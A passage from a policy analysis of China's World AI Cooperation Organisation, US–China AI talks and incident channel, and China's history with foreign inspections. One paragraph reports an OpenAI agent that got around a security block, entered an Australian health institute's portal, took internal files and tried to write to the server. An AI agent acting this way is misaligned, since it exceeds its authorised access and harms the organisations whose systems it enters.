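His figures could still be correct if WAICO follows the UN General Assembly, where "present and voting" excludes members who abstain. If one of the 20 members present abstained, 13 of the remaining 19 votes would be enough. With two abstentions, 12 of 18 would be enough. If only two members were present and one abstained, the other could decide alone. The Council can settle the point in its rules of procedure, which Magliveras expects it to adopt.

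It is slightly surprising that an organisation China designed falls back on voting. China asked for consensus in its 2023 initiative, but under Article 7 a majority can overrule any member. Magliveras mentions no veto or weighted vote for China. With all 29 signatories present, China would need nine others to help it block a proposal. China may have judged the risk small, given who the other members are and how little the Council can apparently demand of them.

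### Money, entry into force and withdrawal

Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. Outside contributions need the Council's approval and must not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese technology company could therefore become a major donor if the Council agreed. Companies have no vote, but a Secretariat that depends on a few donors may be reluctant to displease them.

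The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China was the first country to ratify and would keep working to bring the organisation into operation. Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, presented ratification less than four months after the launch as proof of commitment. The Russian government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian news agency Tatar-inform. Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification, so one more government would be enough to bring the agreement into force.

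Magliveras warns that this low threshold could leave WAICO as little more than an arrangement between two or three states if few others ratified. Even if many joined later, the first members could already have adopted the financial regulations, the scale of contributions and the rules of procedure. In a Council of three, China and Russia together would have the two votes needed. A careful founder would postpone these decisions until more members had ratified, but Magliveras describes nothing that would require it to wait.

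Article 17 makes it easy for a member to leave the organisation by giving written notice and setting a withdrawal date at least a year ahead. The member must still meet obligations it has already incurred, such as unpaid contributions. A government that lost an important vote could leave twelve months later, which limits how much the majority can impose on any member.

### No apparent duty to report or admit inspectors

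Magliveras's account of the agreement mentions no duty for members to report on their AI systems, submit models for evaluation or admit inspectors. The only duty he spells out is to pay contributions. He does not discuss Articles 4, 8, 11 to 14 or 16, some of which probably cover legal status, immunities, disputes and amendments, as founding treaties usually do. A lawyer asking whether WAICO could regulate AI would hardly have left out an inspection power, since it would be the agreement's most remarkable feature.

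Members could pursue the stated purpose of addressing risks collectively simply by exchanging voluntary reports or comparing national rules. If one member suspected another of training a dangerous model, it could raise the matter in the Council, but the other could refuse to answer without breaking any duty that Magliveras describes.

WAICO could take on a larger role in safety over time. The Council could set up a working group to write a testing standard, which each member's laboratories could then apply. This would make national test results easier to compare, though outsiders would still have to trust the laboratories. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could also issue "legally binding principles and guidelines" without a new treaty, but he does not cite an article that gives the Council this power over members. Without such an article, a guideline would bind only the governments that agreed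 to it.

The treaty does not provide for inspections. Most organisations for technical cooperation have no inspectors, and many of the founding members have no advanced AI to inspect, so this does not show that China would refuse inspections. But when China proposed a body for AI, it chose a model close to its capacity-building resolution at the UN, with a permanent staff and a budget. It could have included a modest reporting duty without contradicting its cyber sovereignty doctrine.

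### The founding members

The 29 original signatories include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kenya. BRICS Africa Channel names South Africa's science minister, Blade Nzimande, as the country's representative. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC also lists Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, which brings the total to 37. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. The ministry uses the term for any country that has signed, although the treaty binds a country only once it has ratified and the agreement is in force.

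| Region, as SESEC divides it | Signed on 16 July | Signed soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | 13 | 3 |
| Africa | 10 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 1 |
| Europe | 2 | 1 |

SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's population. That estimate is high, because they have about 3.3 billion people, or two-fifths of the total. More than 40 percent of those people live in China.

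SESEC's list does not include the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea or any EU member. Magliveras thinks the EU will never be interested because it already has a mandatory AI law. This is a weak reason, since China also has binding AI rules, and WAICO does not seem to require countries to change theirs. Distrust of Beijing, or a preference for forums that these governments already run, would better explain their absence.

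The developing countries that have not signed, including Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and India, matter more to China's case for WAICO. India is the world's most populous country, so an organisation without it can hardly represent the Global South as a whole.

Some governments may be slow to sign. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that followed the signing. A minister can attend a conference at short notice but often needs cabinet approval to sign a treaty. Eight more countries signed within weeks.

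### Whether WAICO is an exclusive group

WAICO is open to the criticism that China has built the kind of bloc it accuses others of building. Magliveras calls it "a project devised and so far executed by one state". Its seat is in Shanghai, and Xi described its founding as "a major move by China". SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, in which China deals with many poorer governments that depend on it for money and technology. Chinese commentators also present WAICO as one side in a contest. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese research institute that contrasts WAICO with an American approach based on export controls and exclusive small groups.

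China's reply begins with the membership rule. Under Article 10 any state may join, and Magliveras finds no political or technical criteria. The network of AI safety institutes had no such rule. By Beijing's own definition, WAICO is therefore not exclusive, but its Council approves applications and could presumably reject one. "Any state" also leaves out Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made.

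The founding members also differ in their political alignments. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS but are not on SESEC's list, which counts against a suggestion, mentioned by Magliveras, that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS. The overlap with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is closer, since India was the only one of its ten members in 2025 that did not sign. Other signatories work with Western governments on AI. Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes, and Indonesia signed the Seoul statement on AI safety. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD-linked group that SESEC treats as WAICO's Western counterpart. Signing in Shanghai gave these governments a way to get more help without choosing China over the United States.

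The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. He added that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His presence makes it harder to dismiss WAICO as a rival to the UN, but it does not place the organisation under UN supervision. His warning would apply equally to WAICO if one country ran it in practice.

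China's influence will depend less on the membership rule than on who runs and funds the Secretariat and who drafts the standards. SESEC reported that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership. Magliveras notes Basu's suggestion that China will use WAICO to influence discussions at the UN. A common position among 38 governments would carry weight there, though any text they drafted would need the support of states that have not joined.

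## US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States has stayed out of WAICO, so China has to deal directly with its main rival in AI. The two governments have held talks on AI since 2024. They have agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither has promised to let the other examine its models or data centres, and there is no public sign that either asked.

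### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and covered technological risks and global governance, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). The session produced no agreement.

The two governments published separate accounts. The White House said the two sides had discussed their approaches to AI safety and that the American delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and argued that the UN should be the main channel for governance. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls, so the talks could not have settled Beijing's main complaint.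 CCTV's chronology lists no second session before 2026.

The two presidents reached a more definite agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese and American accounts of this agreement matched closely. The nuclear pledge was new for China, but the United States had already made it publicly in 2022, along with Britain and France.

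The promise was easy to make, since neither government wants a machine to launch its missiles. It is also narrow, because a commander who orders a launch after an AI system wrongly reports an incoming attack has still kept the decision in human hands. The presidents agreed on no way to check the promise, and an outsider could check it only by studying a country's nuclear command system, which no nuclear power would allow. The statement still gives each government a public standard to hold the other to.

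### The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to CCTV, he and Xi had a constructive exchange on AI and agreed to hold a government dialogue, which largely restored what Biden and Xi had arranged in 2023. Fudan University (2026) wrote that the meeting had helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for US–China talks. But DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

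The two governments also presented the visit differently. The United States described it as a businesslike reset of trade, while China described it as the start of a multi-year framework for "strategic stability", according to the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would not be discussing AI guardrails if China were leading the AI race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world". China could hardly accept that while claiming an equal say in international rules.

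Trade officials prepared the next agreement. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the trade talks at some length but mentioned AI in only one sentence. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

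Xi arrived in Washington that week. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly identical words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text keeps "AI", although the White House said both sides had agreed on the new term. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and the State Council "in" November.

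Both texts refer to "incidents" without defining the word, whereas the American proposal limited it to threats to national security. The texts are vaguer than the proposal on this point, the only one on which a published proposal can be compared with the result.

### What an incident channel requires

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told CCTV that the United States and China could use something like a "red telephone", a reference to the encrypted telegraph link that Moscow and Washington opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders could use that link to explain military moves they had ordered themselves. An AI channel would be harder to run because a private company may cause an incident without its government knowing.

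Each government would therefore first need a domestic rule requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, as Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent collecting health data worked around a security block and entered a portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. CCTV reports that OpenAI noticed only during a review in August and told the Australians on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Washington would probably have had nothing to pass on to Beijing that summer.

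The governments would also have to agree on when to send a warning. Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian break-in would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would give the other country time to protect itself, but it would oblige each government to reveal many embarrassing failures that hurt nobody.

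Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better, because a government that has ordered an attack will not announce it. After an attack, the victim's government could still use the channel to ask questions, and an accused government could use it to deny responsibility before the other retaliates. Sisson said both leaders should be told quickly if an incident involved nuclear command systems.

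Triolo thought each side would need dedicated technical staff to read and understand the messages, either in its existing safety institutions or in a new regulatory body. In China, the AI Safety and Development Association could supply experts, but a state regulator would have to take part because the association cannot compel companies to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

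It is also unclear whether the channel is operating yet. By early October, Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society had told CCTV that he understood it was already operating. But in November Bessent was still saying that the two countries were setting it up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The hardest part may be keeping the messages from revealing too much. A warning that a model has escaped its test environment reveals what the model can do and which safeguard failed, and the recipient could use that information to attack the same weakness elsewhere. Governments can reduce this risk by sending only what the other side needs to defend itself, such as a list of affected internet addresses and the time of the intrusion, without describing the model. Triolo said the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well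 it protected sensitive information.

Each government decides what its companies must report, whether an incident is serious enough to report to the other, and how much to disclose. Neither published text obliges a government to answer follow-up questions or hand over a company's records. If an American hospital traced an attack to a Chinese company's agent, Washington could ask Beijing for an explanation, but Beijing could decide how much to give.

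The arrangement therefore fits easily with cyber sovereignty, but the same freedom makes silence hard to interpret. A month without alerts could mean that nothing happened, that a company failed to notice an incident, or that a government chose to hide one. Concealment is risky because the victim may discover the intrusion on its own. If a government were caught hiding a serious incident, its later reassurances would be less likely to be believed, even when they were true.

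### Bessent's speech and the testing of models

On 10 November 2026, Bessent set out his expectations for the dialogue at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released his prepared remarks the same day, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he warned against any "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

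Such an exchange would concern testing methods. If both countries test whether a model can break into a bank's network, their experts could compare which tasks they set, how many attempts they allow and how much help the testers give. They could do this without showing each other their models or test results. They would learn whether a pass in one country means roughly the same as a pass in the other, which matters if the governments ever want to rely on each other's tests. Tests for weapons knowledge would still be too dangerous to share in detail.

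In a statement that China did not sign, ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit had also planned to share good practice in evaluating models. A bilateral exchange would bring China closer to that part of the statement. But Bessent described what the United States expected, and China has not publicly promised the same.

Chinese media coverage gives only a slight hint of Beijing's attitude. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a Xinhua report, mentions Bessent's remarks on shared risks and misunderstandings but omits the testing of models. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (ifeng, 2026), from the Phoenix media group, includes it. Xinhua's omission could reflect official caution, but its report was a short account of a gala dinner with several speakers.

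In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments go further and next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A shared list of duties would commit each government to regulating its own companies, whereas an exchange of methods does not affect domestic law. Each government could still enforce the list through its own regulators.

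### Shenzhen and the session due in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump spoke of at least minimal safeguards, but when a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. On 20 November, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when the governments would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)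 notes.

Bessent reported a more specific result, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not run major military operations on its own. This would extend the Lima pledge, which both governments put in writing, well beyond nuclear weapons. But the only source for the Shenzhen agreement is Bessent's description. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to human control of AI in general and does not mention limits on military systems, as the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

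Even if China accepts that description, the two militaries would have to decide whether involvement means that a commander approves a whole operation once, confirms every strike, or something else. In an incident that CNN reported in September and CCTV retold, American forces were preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report linked it to nuclear material. An officer checked the report at the last moment and discovered that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Humans were involved throughout, but the mistake was prevented because one officer decided to look at the source. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

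It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington could count the leaders' conversation as the exchange it had promised. Chinese-language reports describe the dialogue as a separate session. According to 聯合新聞網, the two sides set it for 27 November and prepared it through their existing trade talks. In a caption to Abiri's article on 24 November, Caixin also described the dialogue as still to come that month. There is no confirmation that officials met on the 27th, and no result has been published. The principle of exchanging testing methods therefore remains an American expectation.

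### Sovereignty and export controls in the Chinese accounts

The table shows where Chinese accounts of the five meetings use the language of sovereignty or complain about restrictions on technology.

| Meeting | Result on AI | In the passage on AI | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views | Objection to American restrictions; UN as main channel | The meeting was only about AI |
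| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear-use decisions | Neither | Mutual respect; criticism of technology barriers |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold a dialogue | Neither, in CCTV's summary | "Respect" in the formula for overall relations |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Neither | "Mutual respect" in the report on the New York trade talks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Call for coordination and human control | Neither | "Respect, fairness, and reciprocity" in police and migration matters |

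After Geneva, Beijing stopped attaching these complaints to what it agreed to on AI, partly because the later meetings covered many subjects and Chinese officials could complain about chips as a trade issue. The change still made agreement easier, because the United States could accept a sentence on incidents without conceding anything about sovereignty or exports.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit based the US–China relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". At the November dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said the presidents had agreed on a relationship of "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The word "respect" alone is poor evidence that China was invoking its cyber sovereignty doctrine. It can be a diplomatic way of asking others not to interfere, but Bessent also used it that evening, when he described a friendship between the presidents built on "mutual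 respect".

Beijing still objects to export controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the new rules. State media link export controls to the AI dialogue when the government does not. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the state news site China Economic Net that welcomes the dialogue, argues that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation and reduce the room for cooperation.

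### Limits set in Washington

The result reflects American preferences in several ways, most obviously in that the dialogue has no link to an international institution. China has argued since Geneva that the UN should be the main channel. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

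Washington also resisted limits on the technology itself. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By November he was more willing to discuss them, but in Shenzhen he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation". China's proposals call for testing by level of risk, so the lack of common standards is hard to blame on Beijing alone.

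The AI agreement did not cover chips because the United States wanted to keep its lead. Trump said after Shenzhen that he wanted to sell China only "older chips". According to 聯合新聞網, Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks. China would gladly have discussed relaxing the chip controls.

The absence of inspections is harder to attribute. Both governments insist on reciprocity, so if American inspectors could enter a Chinese data centre, Chinese inspectors would expect to enter an American one. A US administration that does not want to share its technological lead has strong reasons to avoid that arrangement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said the United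 States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China may therefore never have had to decide whether inspections are compatible with its doctrine.

The dialogue also depends on US–China relations outside AI. He Lifeng and Bessent lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks, and the trade truce expires in January 2027, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026). A dispute over tariffs or chips could therefore interrupt AI safety talks even if neither side objected to the agenda.

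## Foreign inspections China has accepted and refused

No government is known to have asked China to open its AI models or data centres to inspection, but foreign governments and international bodies have asked to inspect Chinese chemical plants, nuclear facilities, accounting firms and laboratories. China accepted most of these inspections, though sometimes late and usually after hard bargaining over the terms. Its position on sovereignty therefore does not rule out all intrusive checks.

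### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, requires members to destroy any chemical weapons they hold and to declare industrial plants that handle the ingredients. Some of these plants make ordinary products, because a chemical used in flame retardants can also be used to make nerve gas. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit the plants to check the declarations.

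The negotiators found it harder to agree on inspections of sites that a government had not declared. Johnson (2009) recounts in *Unfinished Business* that the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in 1984, and that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev indicated four years later that he would agree. American officials then began to worry about what foreign inspectors might learn in the United States, and in July 1991 they proposed a slower and much weaker procedure. China, India, Iran and Pakistan gave this version guarded approval. Most governments wanted a stronger one, because they had just learned that Saddam Hussein had evaded nuclear inspections in Iraq.

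The final treaty was stricter than the version China had favoured. Any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member's territory, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority. In return, the host may use "managed access", which lets it cover equipment or withhold documents unrelated to chemical weapons, provided it tries to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. China ratified the convention on 25 April 1997, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in time to be an original member. Staying out would have hurt its chemical industry, since members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members.

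China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, or about 25 a year, according to a Chinese white paper on arms control that China Daily reproduced. Of these, 508 took place at civilian industrial sites, and no other member had reached 500. The remaining 193 probably include visits to sites where Japan is destroying chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. In a July 2025 statement published by the OPCW (2025), China said it pays over 20 percent of the organisation's budget.

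The arrangement came under strain during the pandemic. In 2022 the OPCW's Director-General blamed China for delays to inspections, and the Chinese delegation replied that this was "inconsistent with the facts". In its statement (OPCW, 2022), the delegation pointed out that China had always received more inspections than any other member. It promised to keep receiving inspectors but asked the OPCW to respect China's COVID-19 rules. China was therefore disputing the timing of visits and did not contest the inspectors' right to come.

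This is good evidence that China can tolerate frequent foreign inspections of its factories, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to an accusation, because these visits were mostly routine checks of sites China had declared itself. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so China has never had to host one.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) conducts inspections, called safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including China, have no such duty. They offer a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect.

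China accepted safeguards in an agreement with the IAEA dated 20 September 1988, more than three years before it joined the NPT. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country "voluntarily placed" its civilian facilities under safeguards. Because China could leave military sites off the list of safeguarded facilities, it did not have to overcome any objection about military secrets.

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme led to a demand for broader inspections. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, but inspectors had concentrated on what it declared. The IAEA explains that an effective system also had to look for undeclared material and activities, and its board approved a model Additional Protocol to do this in May 1997. Under the model, states without nuclear weapons must report much more about their nuclear industries and let inspectors visit more places at short notice, including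 parts of a site where they have declared no nuclear material.

Nuclear-weapon states can choose which measures in the International Atomic Energy Agency's Model Additional Protocol to accept. A practical reason is that inspectors have little use for proof that China has a weapons programme. These states' protocols are mainly useful for detecting secret programmes elsewhere, for instance by comparing an exporter's reported sales with the buyer's declarations. China signed its protocol in December 1998, and it entered into force in March 2002, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which also notes that China was the first nuclear-weapon state to complete the necessary domestic procedures.

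China's early acceptance shows some willingness to cooperate, but the protocol required little of it. China can keep a reactor outside safeguards by leaving it off a list, which a country such as Japan or Brazil cannot do. The case also complicates China's demand for equal treatment, because Beijing accepted an unequal system that worked in its favour.

### The nuclear test ban talks

Military secrets were much harder to keep out of the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, held in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford University report, calls them the first important talks on a multilateral disarmament treaty in which China took part from beginning to end. China was still testing nuclear weapons when the talks began.

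The negotiators planned a worldwide network of stations to detect explosions by their shock waves, sounds and radioactive traces. Their data cannot always distinguish a small nuclear test from an earthquake or a mine blast. If the data remained ambiguous, inspectors would have to look on site for evidence such as aftershocks, radioactive gases or signs of recent drilling. Some of this evidence disappears quickly, so the United States wanted inspectors to arrive soon after a request. It also wanted to let governments support a request with information from their own satellites and other intelligence sources, which negotiators called "national technical means".

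China objected to both demands. Johnson reports that it feared espionage and interference in its sovereign affairs, and wanted inspections only as a last resort after consultation had failed. China called national intelligence "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", and its ambassador, Sha Zukang, accused governments that relied on it of appointing themselves world policeman. China also complained that it had been a victim of false American intelligence. A recent example was the *Yinhe*, a Chinese freighter that the United States accused in 1993 of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none.

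China itself proposed monitoring by satellite, so its objection was to who controlled the information. It wanted the treaty organisation to have its own satellites, paid for internationally, along with about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Every member would have had access to the same evidence. Most delegations thought the satellites far too expensive, and only Pakistan supported the idea. Many developing countries still shared China's worry that a few powers with advanced intelligence services would decide whom to accuse.

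In September 1995 China said it would not accept inspections triggered by national intelligence or "any other information" from outside the treaty's own network. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, said his government could not accept a treaty without such information. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman of the talks, gave the Americans most of what they wanted. His text of 28 June 1996 allowed inspection requests to draw on national technical means if this was "consistent with generally recognised principles of international law". Delegates understood this condition to exclude spying. Ramaker also put on record that verification would respect members' sovereignty. China accepted the text without the ban on national intelligence it had demanded.

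China gained more on the vote needed to start an inspection. Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. For nuclear tests, China wanted an inspection to go ahead only if enough members of a 51-seat Executive Council voted for it. Ramaker accepted this but proposed a simple majority, or 26 votes. Sha wanted two-thirds, or 34, and warned that China could not sign otherwise. Britain, France and Russia indicated that they could accept three-fifths, and Sha then offered this to the Americans. The final text requires at least 30 votes, halfway between 26 and 34. A government trying to block an inspection therefore needs 22 members to withhold their support, compared with 18 under China's original proposal.

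Several other terms protect the country under inspection:

- inspectors start with less intrusive methods, and the Council must vote again before they can drill;
- the host may use managed access to protect sensitive sites that have nothing to do with a nuclear test;
- a government that makes a "frivolous or abusive" request may have to pay the costs or face other penalties.

Other governments wanted similar protection. Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, pressed for a two-thirds vote and long consultations because it feared that hostile neighbours would use inspections to enter its nuclear facility at Dimona. China invoked sovereignty, but it also had an ordinary military interest in secrecy, as did Israel, a close American ally.

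The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has strong inspection terms, requiring inspectors to arrive within a week of a request. But nobody can use them yet because the treaty is not in force. China signed it in September 1996 but has not ratified it. China and the United States are among the 44 named states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, including some in China, and the CTBTO, its preparatory organisation, reports that its head has visited several there. China is thus willing to host equipment for an international monitoring system, but it has never had to admit a test-ban inspection team.

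### Audit papers and state secrets

The longest dispute over access to Chinese records was about accounting. Companies that sell shares in the United States must have their accounts checked by an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created this regulator in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Its inspectors select some of an auditor's past audits and read the work papers, which contain the evidence behind the auditor's opinion. They might check whether the auditor asked the bank to confirm a company's cash balance or relied on the company's own figure.

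Many Chinese companies raised money in New York but used auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. The PCAOB wanted the same access to these auditors as it had elsewhere. According to Orrick (2022), an American law firm, the resulting stand-off lasted more than a decade.

China's objection rested on several laws. The law firm DLA Piper (2022) reports that Chinese authorities invoked state secrets to block full inspections. The Accountant, a trade publication, adds that Chinese law required companies to keep records of their business in China inside the country, and that national security rules limited foreign access. In March 2020 a revised Securities Law made the claim to sovereignty explicit by barring foreign regulators from directly investigating or collecting evidence on Chinese territory. It also barred Chinese companies and individuals from handing over documents without official consent.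 The *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* papers contain much the same rule for data.

The objection was partly legitimate. An audit of a state-owned telecommunications company could contain details of government customers or sensitive sites, and an American regulator might have to pass information on to other agencies. But Chinese law defines state secrets broadly, and a rule that protects a sensitive contract can also hide invented sales. The companies had also chosen to raise money from American investors, whose protection depended on these checks. Most other countries had allowed the inspections, though they also have secrets to protect.

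The harm from weak oversight became obvious in 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted fabricating roughly $300 million of sales. That December the United States enacted the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The law's inspection test names no country. Justia (2021), which reproduces an official notice, explains that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) must determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting auditors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then identifies the companies that use those auditors. After three consecutive years without access, the SEC would have to ban trading in those companies' shares.

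In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not inspect auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. This started the countdown to a possible US trading ban for more than 200 Chinese companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *PCAOB Announces Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Public Accounting Firms* (2022). The PCAOB could stop the countdown only by finding that it had complete access. Promises of better cooperation, which the two sides had made before, would no longer be enough.

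### The protocol of August 2022

Orrick dates the softening of China's position to April 2022, when the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) proposed dropping a requirement that Chinese regulators lead on-site inspections. In mid-August, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure reduced the number of politically sensitive files that American inspectors could request in future, although past audits remained open to inspection.

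The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed a Statement of Protocol on 26 August, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB'S Vacating 2021 Determination Under HFCAA Lowers the Risk of Delisting* (2022). The American terms, as TMTPost reports them, left little room for Chinese control. The PCAOB could

- choose the auditors to inspect without consulting the Chinese government;
- see complete work papers, with nothing removed;
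- keep whatever information it needed;
- interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

The CSRC described the same agreement differently, emphasising that the terms were reciprocal and that Chinese regulators could also inspect auditors in the United States. It added that the Americans would obtain documents through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews. The two descriptions are compatible if Chinese officials pass on every document and do not obstruct the interviews. Washington could claim full access, while Beijing could claim that no foreign regulator was acting on its own in China. Reciprocity was a small concession for the United States, since few American auditors do work that a Chinese regulator would need to check.

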